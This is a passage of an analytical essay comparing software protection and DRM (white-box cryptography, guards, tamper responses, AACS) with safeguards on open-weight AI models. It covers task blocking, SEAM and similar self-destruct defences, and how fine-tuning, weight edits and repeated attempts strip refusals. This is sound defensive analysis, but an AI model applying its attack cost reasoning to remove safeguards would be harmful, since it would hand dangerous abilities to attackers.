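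Fine-tuning gives Anna the same advantage against a model. She doesn't need to know which weights produce the refusals or how the developer trained the model to refuse, because the training program finds the necessary changes. Open-weight models have therefore faced this kind of attack from the beginning.

### Defences borrowed from chips

Chip designers had already developed defences against power measurements, and white-box designers tried them. One is to split each sensitive bit x into n pieces, most of them random:

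$$x = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus x_n$$

An attacker who is missing even one piece learns nothing about x. On a chip, where every measurement is noisy, the difficulty of combining the pieces grows exponentially with n. In software the attacker can record every value exactly. Goubin and colleagues explain that he can then find the right combination by solving a system of linear equations, in a time roughly proportional to

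$$|K| \times w^{2.8}$$

Here |K| is the number of key guesses and w is the number of values recorded in each run. The number of pieces doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling w makes the attack take about seven times as long, but a longer program also runs more slowly for every honest user.

Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg proposed a different split, x = ab ⊕ c, where a and b are random bits. An attacker can't undo it by adding up pieces, but on its own it is weak against DCA. The product ab is 1 only when both bits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so c equals x three times out of four, more than enough for a statistical attack. They therefore suggested combining both kinds of split.

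All these defences need random numbers, which a white-box program can't safely get from outside. Bos and Michiels, of the chip maker NXP, point out that the attacker can switch off the source. The program has to calculate its "random" numbers from the message instead, so the attacker can make it repeat them by supplying the same message again.

### Four public contests

Many companies sell white-box products without disclosing how they work, so outsiders can't easily tell whether secret designs are stronger than published ones. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) explains that companies had begun to rely on secret home-made designs because sound ones were so hard to find. The WhibOx contests offered a way to test secret designs. Designers could submit a program containing a hidden key without explaining the design or giving their names, and anyone could download the program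 and try to extract the key.

| Year | What the program did | Entries | Broken by the deadline | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 24 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | 47 | Almost 5 days |

The first row makes white-box cryptography look worse than it is. Alpirez Bock and Treff (2020), in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*, re-tested the entries and found that 37 of the 94 were plain AES programs with no white-box protection. Another 13 used ordinary code obfuscation or tables like those of Chow and colleagues. A fully automated DCA attack broke all 50, and contestants had broken each within minutes.

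An automated *fault attack*, which flips bits during the calculation and analyses the resulting wrong answers, broke 14 more. Alpirez Bock and Treff broke another 12 by adapting their attacks by hand. One needed a more elaborate analysis that ran for 16 hours, although a contestant had broken it in an hour and 18 minutes. The remaining 17 withstood all their methods, but contestants had broken those too. Automated attacks broke most of the entries, but the best ones still took skilled work to break. The winner, by Biryukov and Udovenko, lasted 28 days. Goubin and colleagues know of only one successful attack on it, which took heavy reverse engineering.

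The second contest gave extra credit to small, fast programs, according to WhibOx (2019). Three entries, again by Biryukov and Udovenko, were still unbroken at the deadline. They used both kinds of split, shuffled the order of operations, and added obfuscation. They were broken after 51, 50 and 30 days. Goubin and colleagues broke all three by tracing how the recorded values depended on one another. This let them find the right pieces without trying every combination.

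In 2021 the organisers replaced AES with ECDSA, the type of signature that Roche attacked in the YubiKey. Signing two different messages with the same secret number k reveals the key. The submitted programs couldn't rely on outside randomness, so they had to derive k from the message. Barbu and colleagues include the team that broke the most entries. In 60 percent of them, the team found two inputs that gave the same k by trying 32,896 simple inputs. In 32 percent, it got what it needed by logging the numbers the program passed to a standard arithmetic library.

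Many of these entries were therefore badly made, and their failure is weak evidence of what a careful designer could do. But the better ones didn't last long either, and more than one team had the skill to break them. Three teams broke 92, 90 and 85 of the 97 entries (WhibOx, 2021).

By 2024 designers had improved somewhat. The winning entry came from the security team of IDEMIA, a company that had supplied some of the best attackers three years earlier. The leading attack team came from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and included one independent researcher. WhibOx (2024) lists 46 breaks by this team out of 47 entries, which is every entry except its own, which the rules barred it from attacking. Because an attacker receives the broken program's accumulated points, the matching scores imply that these two teams broke each other's best entries.

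A program's survival time is only a rough measure of the effort needed to break it. First prize in 2024 was 600 dollars, so a criminal who expected to make a million might have worked harder or hired more people. Contestants also divided their time among dozens of programs. On the other hand, the contests limited the programs' size and running time, and a commercial product can surround its white box with other protections. Still, no program in the contests lasted two months, so it would be unwise to count on a published white-box program surviving for a year.

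### Copying the program instead of the key

Even a perfectly hidden key may give no protection, because an attacker can copy the whole program and use it as it is. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) distinguishes security against this attack, called *code lifting*, from security against extracting the key. If an app can decrypt a film, so can a copy of the app. Designers try to prevent code lifting by tying the program to one device or running part of the calculation on a server. Some make the program enormous so that it is hard to copy unnoticed or share online. AI models often take up many gigabytes, yet people download them from public websites every day, so large size does little to stop sharing.

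The same study examined software that engineers use to design chips. Companies sell chip components as encrypted designs, and a customer's design software has to decrypt them before using them, so the software contains a key. The researchers recovered keys from the products of six suppliers, including Intel, Xilinx and Siemens. They also found and broke three commercial white-box schemes. With a supplier's key, an attacker could decrypt and alter any component encrypted for that supplier's software, whereas the same protection might have been adequate if the key had protected only one customer's file.

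Widevine, Google's DRM for streaming video, limits the damage better. Its strongest level decrypts video inside protected hardware. The weakest, called L3, runs entirely in software and has used a white-box version of AES. In January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken L3 with a fault attack after a few evenings of work. In 2020 another researcher published a browser extension that could decrypt video keys protected by L3, which let people without Buchanan's skill use the break.

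Streaming services kept L3 because many customers' devices have nothing better. The services commonly send those devices only lower-resolution video and reserve the best picture for devices with protected hardware, so breaking L3 doesn't give a pirate the most valuable version of the film. Google can also issue new software and stop serving the old version.

### Obfuscated code and the people who read it

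A program may contain secrets other than keys, such as how it checks a licence. Commercial obfuscators such as VMProtect and Themida make such code hard to follow. They can translate it into instructions for an invented processor, as Denuvo does. Obfuscators can also add false branches. For example, a program can test whether n² + n is even, which it is for every whole number n, and put useless code in the branch for odd results. A person or an analysis tool has to work out that this code never runs. Another technique keeps code encrypted until just before it runs. This hinders somebody who only reads the file, but a white-box attacker can pause the program once it has decrypted the part they want.

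There is little evidence of how long these techniques delay an attacker. In 2014 Mariano Ceccato and colleagues reported five experiments in which university students tried to understand or alter two Java programs. Replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones hindered the students more than adding false branches did. Renaming, the simpler technique, may have worked better because people use names to work out what code is for, whereas a false branch mainly gives them more code to read. This result may not apply to commercial programs, which usually have few meaningful names to remove, or to attackers with better tools.

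Ceccato and colleagues later studied reports by professional security testers who had attacked three protected industrial applications. The testers looked for the easiest attack, and sometimes worked around a protection instead of undoing it. The study described their methods but didn't measure how many days each protection added. That would have required similar professionals to attack the same applications without the protections, which is expensive to arrange.

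Bjorn De Sutter and colleagues reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and found that researchers had no generally accepted method for measuring a protection's strength. They called for better evaluations. Buyers of safes have had standard ratings of resistance to attack for decades, but a buyer who wants to know whether an invented processor will delay a competent attacker by three days or three months usually has to rely on the seller's claims or pay for a test.

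### Language models as reverse engineers

Language models could make the time estimates obsolete before anyone has tested them properly. In 2025 Anton Tkachenko and colleagues gave seven commercial models obfuscated code to untangle. The three obfuscation techniques added false branches, replaced simple instructions with complicated equivalents, and hid the order of the program's steps. Results ranged from complete success without human help to complete failure. False branches gave the least protection, and no model could untangle code that combined all three techniques.

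We can infer little from that failure about the models available in late 2026, which are much better at long programming tasks. Anthropic's Mythos, for instance, quickly turned a published Windows patch into a proof-of-concept exploit. But Windows isn't protected like a commercial DRM program, so we can't infer from this example how long heavily obfuscated code would resist attack.

Automated attacks such as DCA already work without the attacker understanding much of the code. Language models would therefore make the most difference against programs that resist automation, like the 2017 winner and Denuvo, because attackers still need a skilled person to read their code. If an agent could do several weeks of a cracker's work for a few hundred dollars, publishers could no longer count on a shortage of crackers.

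### Why companies keep buying it

Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues (2018) observe that every publicly available white-box program had proved vulnerable to key extraction, yet companies used the technique widely. It can still be useful because a company can change its program before an attacker finishes extracting the key. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) calls programs designed for this purpose *time-limited* white boxes. In many designs the key is stored entirely in the program's tables, so a server can change the key by sending new tables.

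Suppose a company issues a new version every m days, and an attacker needs a days to break each one. If a is less than m, the share of time during which he has a working key is

$$1 - \frac{a}{m}$$

If the company releases a new version every 14 days and each attack takes 28 days, the attacker never has a current key. But if the company changes only the key, his tools from the first break may still work. If he can use them to recover each new key in two days, he has a working key for 12 days out of every 14, or 86 percent. Alpirez Bock and Treff therefore recommend that each new version follow a different design strategy.

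Renewal protects only content the company hasn't sent yet. A film that somebody decrypted with last week's key stays decrypted. The developer of a published model has already sent it out, so renewal can't protect it.

Secrecy about the design is easier for a model developer to imitate. Goubin and colleagues think a secret design can be hard to break in practice, even if a well-informed attacker could break it, because known attacks on published designs don't apply directly. A developer could likewise publish the weights without explaining how it trained the safeguard. An attacker might then waste some time on methods that the safeguard happens to resist.

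Keeping a safeguard's design secret probably helps only a little. The WhibOx entries had secret designs too, and fine-tuning requires even less knowledge of the target than differential computation analysis does. Attackers can also test as many methods as they like on their own copies. Secrecy would make it harder for independent researchers to check the developer's claims, and a weakness might stay unknown to everyone except the people exploiting it. Secrecy is most useful to a company that can replace the design once it leaks.

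Companies also limit what each key can unlock. A payment app can hold keys that are good for only a few purchases, so an attacker who extracts one can't spend indefinitely. Model developers can similarly limit what an attacker gains by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, at least in subjects where filtering works. Unlike the other measures, this one still helps after a break and needs no contact with the holder.

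Finally, a server can check what the program does with its key. A bank can refuse a payment from a cloned app if the amount is unusual or the real phone has just made a purchase in another country. Anna's copy of a model needs no such approval, but a developer could keep some abilities, such as searching a restricted scientific database, on its own servers and publish only the rest as open weights. It could check who uses the database and close suspicious accounts. This safeguard would work only while attackers can't get the same material elsewhere and give it to the model themselves.

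## Self-checking programs and self-destructing models

A company that can't monitor its program from a server can make the program check itself. A self-checking program reads its own instructions while it runs and compares them with what its maker shipped. If they differ, somebody has altered the program, and it can carry out a *tamper response*, such as shutting down, repairing the damage or starting to malfunction. Some researchers have tried to build a similar response into AI models, so that a model stops working when somebody trains it to be harmful.

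### Kernels, guards and testers

In 1996 David Aucsmith of Intel published a design that spread small pieces of code, called integrity verification kernels, through a program. Each kernel checked the digital signature of part of the program, and the kernels also checked one another. Aucsmith kept the kernels encrypted and had each one decrypt itself a piece at a time, so that nobody could read a whole kernel at once.

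In 2001, Hoi Chang and Mikhail Atallah of Purdue University proposed protecting a program with a network of simple *guards*. A typical guard adds up the numbers that represent a stretch of the program's instructions and compares the total with the correct one. Other guards repair an altered stretch by copying the original instructions back over it.

Suppose Bob's set-top box has a payment check, which he wants to change, and three guards:

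| Guard | What it adds up |
|---|---|
| A | The payment check and guard C |
| B | Guard A |
| C | Guard B and the payment check |

If Bob changes the payment check, guards A and C both get a wrong total. If he also removes A, B gets a wrong total because A is missing. He therefore has to find and disable all three guards before he runs the program again, instead of just one if A were the only guard. A real program can have hundreds of guards that look like ordinary code.

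This circle is hard to build because guard A has to contain the correct total for C, C the total for B, and B the total for A. Filling in any one of these numbers changes the next total. In 2001, Bill Horne and colleagues at InterTrust solved this by adding a spare number to each stretch, chosen so that the stretch always gives the same result. For example, if the instructions are 12, 40 and 7, a spare 41 brings the total to 100. Their *testers* can then all check for the same result, so no tester has to store another's total. In this toy version, Bob could change the 40 to 50 and the 41 to 31 without affecting the total. Horne and colleagues made this harder by giving each position a different weight and having several testers check overlapping stretches.

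Programs that imitate an invented processor often generate some of their code as they run, so a designer can't calculate that code's checksums in advance. Ghosh, Hiser and Davidson proposed also creating the network of checks while the program runs.

### The machine belongs to the attacker

A guard can inspect the computer's memory only through the processor and the operating system. It relies on them to return the memory's true contents, and on a PC the attacker controls both.

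*A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes an attack that defeats the designs of Chang and Atallah, Horne and colleagues, and any others in which a program checks itself by adding up its own code. The processor treats an instruction as data when the program reads it for checking, but fetches it separately when the program runs it. Both requests normally go to the same place in memory, but an attacker who controls the operating system can send them to different places. The program then checks the original code while the computer runs the altered code, so the totals are still correct.

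This attack works however many guards a program has, and the attacker doesn't have to find any of them. *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (Van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005) describes it as automated and lists six processor families that make it possible, including those in most PCs and phones. The hypervisor that bypassed Denuvo twenty years later relied on the same weakness.

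*Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* showed that a program can detect this trick by changing some of its own instructions as it runs. If the computer keeps one copy of the code to read and another to run, the change reaches only one of them, and the program can detect the mismatch. A program can also check the results of its calculations instead of its code. Both methods make more work for the attacker, but he can still look for a way to defeat the new check.

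### Hardware that erases its keys

The most drastic response to tampering is to destroy whatever the attacker wants. IBM's 4758, a security module from the late 1990s, kept its keys behind a fine mesh of conductors, and a battery powered its sensors even when the computer was unplugged. If somebody drilled through the mesh, the module erased the keys.

Some memory chips keep their contents for a while without power when very cold, so an attacker might freeze the module to stop it from erasing anything. IBM therefore made the module respond to extreme temperatures too. But a cold enough delivery van could also set off the sensor, so modules of this kind had to be shipped in insulated boxes.

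A false alarm in a bank's module erases keys that the bank needs to process payments. The bank keeps a backup, usually divided among several employees who store their parts in separate safes. They combine the parts and load the keys into a new module, which takes perhaps an afternoon. A thief who triggers the same response has no backup and can no longer get the keys from that module.

### Games that fail late

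A cracker can restore anything a game erases, but the game can keep him from knowing whether he has disabled all its protection. *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, which Insomniac Games released for the PlayStation in 2000, let people play an incompletely cracked copy for some time. A fairy warned them that the copy might be illegal and that they could run into problems. Later the game took away treasures they had collected, and in the final battle it could send them back to the beginning and delete their saved progress.

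Gavin Dodd, a programmer on *Spyro*, explained the method in a 2001 article. If a program stops as soon as a check fails, a cracker can find the check by looking at what ran just before. *Spyro* had many checks, and the effect of failing one appeared much later, in a different part of the game. According to Dodd, pirates took a little over two months to produce a fully working copy, compared with about a week for the previous *Spyro* game. Roughly half of a game's sales can come in those two months. The difference is large, but this compares only two games, and something else may have slowed the crackers down.

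Late failure is effective because testing takes so long. Suppose a cracker has missed one check, which causes a visible fault on average once in every ten hours of play. The probability that he plays for h hours without seeing the fault is

$$e^{-h/10}$$

After ten hours this is still 37 percent. He has to play for 30 hours to bring it down to 5 percent, and if he sees a fault, he has to fix it and start again. If the same check stopped the game at once, he would need only a few seconds.

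### The cost of false alarms

A fault that is hard to trace to the protection is also hard for an honest customer to understand. Someone with a scratched disc or an unusual console might lose twenty hours of progress and never learn why. If a game sells a million copies and its tamper response wrongly affects one buyer in a thousand, 1,000 honest customers are affected. If ten crackers also trigger it, about 99 percent of the cases are false positives.

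The publisher may still gain overall. If each of the 1,000 buyers costs it 100 dollars in refunds and support, it loses 100,000 dollars. On Volckmann's figures, delaying a crack from the release week to the sixth week is worth up to 7.5 million dollars for a game that would earn 50 million. False alarms would cancel the full 7.5 million only if they affected 75,000 buyers, or 7.5 percent. This assumes that those buyers only ask for their money back and don't tell other people that the game is broken.

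Pirates may do that even when the protection works as intended. Michael Fitch of the publisher THQ described how an early pirated copy of *Titan Quest* (2006) still contained some of the game's checks. The copy shut down when players reached a certain quest, and they told other people online that the game was full of bugs. The game was not yet in the shops, so no paying customer could contradict them.

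### Task blocking

A model's weights are only numbers and can't check themselves, so researchers have tried to arrange them to make harmful fine-tuning fail without any check.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, called this *task blocking*. Their aim was that an attacker who wants to teach the model a harmful task should gain nothing by starting from it. For n training examples, they measured his advantage as

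$$E_n(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}}, D_n)\big)$$

Here D_n is the set of examples, f is a way of fine-tuning, and M is the fine-tuned model's score on the harmful task. The first term is the attacker's best score starting from the published weights θ, and the second is his best score starting from random weights. If E is zero or less, he might as well train a new model. Despite its name, this design does not destroy anything.

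The training method simulates an attack of K steps, and then adjusts the original weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{wanted}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k)$$

where θ_k is the weights after k steps of the simulated attack. Each L is the model's error on a task, so the method keeps the error low on the wanted task and makes it high on the harmful one even after an attack. TAR later adapted this approach to chat models.

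Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-tiny, a language model with only about 4 million parameters. The model was meant to identify a person's profession from a short biography, but not the person's gender, which stood in for a harmful task. They first had to replace the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender from ten examples. An attacker who could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings did no better with the blocked model than with random weights, at any amount of data. The blocked model could still identify professions. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating an attack, didn't hinder the attacker at all. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000.

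On a yes-or-no task like this one, a model that gets every question wrong has the highest possible error, but an attacker can get every question right by reversing the model's answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker correct for this.

They acknowledged that the experiment was small and that the developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it. They also expected attackers to find ways around such defences. Blocking one narrow task in a tiny model shows that suitable weights can exist, but gives little evidence of whether a developer could find them for a large model that can do thousands of tasks.

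### How SEAM links harmful training to collapse

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further with SEAM, which is meant to ruin the model's general abilities if somebody fine-tunes it on harmful data. In fine-tuning, the training program calculates a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and then moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradient for harmful examples g_a and the one for ordinary examples g_b. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on ordinary examples changes by about

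$$\Delta L_{\text{ordinary}} \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If it is negative, every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM adjusts the weights before release to make it negative, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

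The first term, L_ul, makes harmful answers less likely before any attack, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. The middle term, L_up, trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The last term, L_sd, is the cosine itself. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model performed close to chance even before an attack. When they left out L_sd, attacks no longer damaged the model's general abilities.

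Minimising the cosine exactly would require a second derivative for every pair of weights, or about 49 billion billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues instead moved the weights a tiny distance, calculated the gradients again and used the change in the gradients as an estimate. Even so, the cosine term roughly tripled the safeguard's training time.

SEAM was tested on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. The main attack trained a Llama 2 model on 1,000 harmful examples in 250 steps. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. Harmfulness is a classifier's score from 0 to 100, and ability is the average score on four general tests, where guessing would get about 25%.

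| Size of each training step (smallest = 1) | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 52 | 3 | 48 |
| 2.5 | 78 | 51 | 3 | 43 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 6 | 39 |
| 5 | 79 | 50 | 0 | 26 |
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 27 |

With small steps, the model kept refusing and lost some of its ability. With large steps, it produced strings of words such as "to" and "the" mixed with punctuation.

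*CTRAP* (2025) aims for a similar collapse. It simulates one step of harmful training and prepares the model to break down if it is later trained on harmful data. According to *Antibody* (2026), the broken model should then answer even harmless questions by repeating a single fixed token.

### False alarms in SEAM

For a self-destructing model, a false alarm would be a collapse caused by harmless fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found little sign of this. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the protected Llama 2 model scored 94.4 percent at judging the tone of film reviews, against 94.0 percent for the unprotected model. On school mathematics, it scored 17.3 percent against 18.8. It also kept its general ability after training on 2,000 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, its ability stayed at 51 percent and its harmfulness stayed below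 10, against a harmfulness of 77 for the unprotected model. So a customer with a few harmful examples in a large dataset would probably not notice the self-destruct mechanism.

However, SEAM can lower a model's general performance before any fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 61.5 percent on the general tests without SEAM and 55.2 percent with it.

### Later tests

Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10 while its ability stayed above 30 percent. They reported that no fine-tuning attack had compromised the Llama 2 model. But two of the 20 attacks they ran on the other four models meet their definition. One left a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a harmfulness of 17.5 and an ability of 40.4 percent, and the other left the 8-billion-parameter one with 12.6 and 35.5 percent. Both models were still far less harmful than their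 unprotected versions, which scored about 78.

An independent test by Kuo and colleagues gave a much worse result. They applied SEAM to Llama 3.1 and fine-tuned the model on harmful data. It then gave harmful answers to 73.4 percent of the test requests, compared with 76.6 percent for the unprotected model. A collapsed model would mostly have produced gibberish, which a judge wouldn't count as a harmful answer, so SEAM evidently failed to make the model collapse most of the time.

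Kuo and colleagues used different training data for SEAM, so they may not have found the settings at which it works best. When Wang and colleagues made one setting, β, a hundred times smaller, an attack that had destroyed the model instead raised its harmfulness score to 67.5 and left its ability score at 47.3. Before relying on SEAM, a developer would need to know that the settings it had chosen would protect its own model against attacks it hadn't tried.

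A related method, SDD (self-degraded defence), did no better. Hossain and colleagues protected three models with it and found that, for two of them, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't test SEAM.

Attacks that involve no training, such as the edit that Kuo and colleagues used, don't trigger the trap. In Wang and colleagues' own test, a similar edit succeeded 98 percent of the time, though adding 500 more varied refusals to the safeguard's training reduced the success rate to 36 percent.

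### The attacker has a backup

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a model that had destroyed itself. They trained it on 10,000 more examples, going through them fifty times, but its ability rose only from 24.5 to 25.8 percent, about half its level before the attack. They concluded that repair might cost as much as training a new model.

But Anna has no reason to repair it. She still has the file she downloaded, so she deletes the ruined copy and starts again. A security module's response is final for a thief because the only key he could reach is gone, while the bank has a backup in its safes. With a published model, the attacker has the same backup as everybody else. (This also makes false alarms less serious, since an honest user whose model collapses loses a training run and not the model.)

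A backup doesn't turn a failing attack into a successful one. If every possible way of making the model harmful destroyed it, Anna could try forever and get nothing. What the backup gives her is the chance to look for a way that works. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, she can expect to spend

$$\frac{c}{q}$$

before she succeeds. The attacks on Llama 2 were tiny. Assuming 250 tokens per example, each used 250,000 tokens, or one twelve-hundredth of the text in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues on a model of about the same size. If that one cost 200 dollars, each of these cost about 17 cents. If one attempt in 40 succeeds, Anna can expect to spend about 7 dollars, and if one in 1,000 does, about 170. Hossain and colleagues in effect assumed an attacker with a backup when they tried 40 settings and threw away any result that had lost too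 much general ability.

The trap would be more useful on a company's own fine-tuning service, where the attacker has no copy of the weights. A customer whose model collapses has to pay for another training job, and forty failed attempts would look suspicious.

With a downloaded model, the main work left is recognising success. SEAM adds little to that work, because Anna can see in seconds that a page of "to the the" is useless. *Spyro* suggests that a different kind of failure would cost her more. If the model stayed fluent but gave subtly wrong answers about dangerous subjects, she might need an expert to check each attempt. At 100 dollars a check, checking 40 attempts would cost 4,000 dollars, hundreds of times as much as the computing. She could reduce that cost if she had questions with known answers.

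A model like that would also be much more dangerous to honest users. A hospital that triggered the trap while training the model on poisoning cases would get confident, wrong advice about treatment. Having a backup would not help, because nobody would know they needed it.

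## One break for all copies, and copies made different

Pirates took about two months to crack *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, but anyone who then got the cracked copy needed none of their skill. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002), a paper by four Microsoft employees, argued that this kind of sharing makes the strength of a copy protection almost irrelevant. It assumed that a few buyers of any popular work will always get it into a form they can copy, that people copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link them. The "darknet" is whatever networks people use to share the copies. If all three assumptions hold, stronger protection delays the first free copy but doesn't stop people from sharing it once it exists. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology-policy blog, called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

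The argument depends on how well connected people are. Suppose 1,000 people want a film, and ten of them can break its protection. If the 1,000 live in 50 isolated groups of 20, those ten can supply at most ten groups, or 200 people. If all 1,000 use the same website, one break supplies everybody. Biddle and colleagues accepted that even weak protection is highly effective among isolated groups. They thought sophisticated protection would be useless only if copies immediately reached everyone who wanted them, and most real cases are somewhere in between.

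### Splitting the cost of the first break

Let C be the first-break cost, c the repeat cost, and n the number of people who use the break. The average cost per person is

$$\frac{C}{n} + c$$

If the first break costs 10,000 dollars, each repetition costs 1 dollar and 1,000 people use it, the average cost per user is 10 + 1 = 11 dollars. Doubling the first-break cost raises the average to 21 dollars, and so does raising the repeat cost to 11 dollars. With the original costs and a million users, the average is 1.01 dollars.

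People rarely split the cost like this. Usually one person pays the 10,000 dollars and the other 999 pay a dollar each. The cost of the first break therefore still matters if nobody will pay it, or if whoever pays it doesn't share the result. Someone planning a crime has good reason to keep quiet, but hobbyists often publish what they break, for the reputation or on principle, and the criminal can use their work. A barrier of 10,000 dollars stopped 950 of the thousand invented attackers in the earlier table, but it stops none of them once one of the other 50, or a hobbyist, puts the stripped model online.

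### Methods, tools and results

A low repeat cost can come from sharing a description of the attack, a program that carries it out, or the unprotected object itself.

| What people share | What the next person needs | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A method | A protected copy, skill and perhaps equipment | Attacks that need rare skill or equipment, and a different secret in each copy |
| A tool | A protected copy and a few minutes | Differences between copies, and updates that make the tool fail |
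| A result | A download | Removing it from websites, tracing whoever leaked it, and withholding updates or online services |

The doctoral student published a method for attacking the laundry card, not a tool such as an app that could refill any card. A refilled card is hard to share, because only one person can use it at a time. But once someone has removed the protection from a film, game or model, copies of the result work as well as the first one.

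*Individualization* means making each copy different, so that an attack on one copy fails on the others or so that the maker can trace a leak. It can work well against shared methods and tools, but it can't stop people from using a shared result. For example, a decrypted film plays on any machine, whichever disc it came from.

### Programs that differ from copy to copy

In 1993 Frederick Cohen suggested protecting operating systems by giving each computer different code that does the same job. For example, a program can add 2 to a number and then 3, add 3 and then 2, or add 5. In 1997 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues took up the idea, noting that diversity helps living populations survive disease. They added gaps of random size to the layout of programs' data in memory, and an existing attack that relied on exact positions failed.

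Operating systems now rearrange memory in a similar way whenever a program starts. This helps only if there are too many arrangements for an attacker to try. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server protected by an early version of this defense, which had about 65,000 arrangements. They guessed repeatedly and got in after an average of 216 seconds.

Those attackers were strangers on a network, but someone who holds a copy can inspect its arrangement, so diversity does little to prevent the first break. In 2004 Bertrand Anckaert and colleagues proposed using diversity against later breaks. If Bob and Carla have different versions of a program, a tool that unlocks Bob's by changing a particular instruction will probably damage Carla's. Anckaert, Jakubowski and colleagues (2007), in *Run-Time Randomization to Mitigate Tampering*, describe the aim as minimising the impact of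 a successful attack.

Bob can still give Carla his entire cracked program. To counter this, Anckaert, Jakubowski and Venkatesan's *Proteus* (2006) proposes making copies different and tailoring each update to fit only one version. Everyone using Bob's cracked program would then need the update for his version, and the maker could notice this or refuse to supply it. Atallah, Bryant and Stytz (2004) described encrypting each copy for one processor so that other computers couldn't run it, which works until somebody extracts a decrypted copy.

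There is some evidence that updates and individual marks help. Anderson writes in *Security Engineering* (2020) that running unlicensed software became crazy once Microsoft began monthly security updates in 2003. He also reports that, after Microsoft began registering copies of Office online, it found that a third of those sold in Germany were counterfeit and traced them to a small factory near Cambridge. Diversifying a program can also make it harder to find a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere found in *Protecting your software updates* that this severely weakened the tools that compare a program's old and new versions.

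However, if copies differ, the maker has to produce, test and support many versions. *Proteus* varied programs by translating parts of them into instructions for an invented processor, which slowed them down so much that its designers advised against using it where speed matters. Publishers also like to distribute identical copies, and factories stamp identical discs. As a compromise, the 2007 design gives everyone the same program but varies the program's behaviour as it runs. Denuvo varies its protection from game to game, but one crack still works for every copy of a given game.

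### DVD encryption and AACS

A film studio can't easily press a different disc for every customer, but manufacturers can put different keys in different players. CSS, the DVD encryption system, had about 400 player keys, divided among manufacturers. Each disc stored a copy of its own key encrypted with each player key. If a player key leaked, studios could in principle leave the copy encrypted with that key off new discs.

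In 1999 programmers extracted a key that one maker of player software had failed to hide, and someone published DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The encryption was so weak that within weeks people had worked out many other player keys and a way to calculate a disc's key without any of them. So leaving the leaked key off new discs would have achieved nothing. Biddle and colleagues describe how the code spread across websites and onto T-shirts. They also note that DVDs sold far better than the industry had hoped, so even a complete break of the encryption didn't ruin the product.

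The designers of AACS, the system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, expected keys to leak and planned to blacklist them. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a series of blog posts from 2007, explains how this works:

1. Each player has a few hundred *device keys*, from which it can calculate a few billion *processing keys*. It shares each processing key with some other players.
2. A disc lists the processing keys that open it. A player that can calculate one of them uses it to get the *title key*, which decrypts the film.
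3. To blacklist a player, the AACS authority changes the list on new discs so that this player can't calculate any key on it.

The list stays short because of a method that Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeffery Lotspiech published in 2001. It arranges all players in a tree, and one entry can cover a whole branch except for one smaller branch inside it. Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, so excluding 100 players takes at most 199, even if a billion players exist.

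The damage from a leak depends on the type of key. A title key opens one film, while a player's device keys open every disc that the player can play. A processing key should be somewhere in between, but in early 2007 every disc listed the same 512 processing keys. That February, someone called Arnezami published one of them, which opened all existing discs. The key was also little help in identifying the player he had used, because one player in 512 could have calculated it. If the discs had used different lists, he would have had to publish many keys, and each would have narrowed the search for his player.

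Blacklisting was also slow. The authority had to give manufacturers 90 days' notice, and the first discs to exclude the leaked player keys were due in May, about three months after the first leak. Days before those discs went on sale, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program to open them, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*. The company had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until needed. An attacker with four such keys could release them one at a time and stay ahead for about a year without breaking another player.

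AACS held up better than CSS because a blacklisted key stopped working on later discs. The key still opened earlier discs, though, and a person who downloads a decrypted film doesn't need a key.

### Tracing a leak when pirates work together

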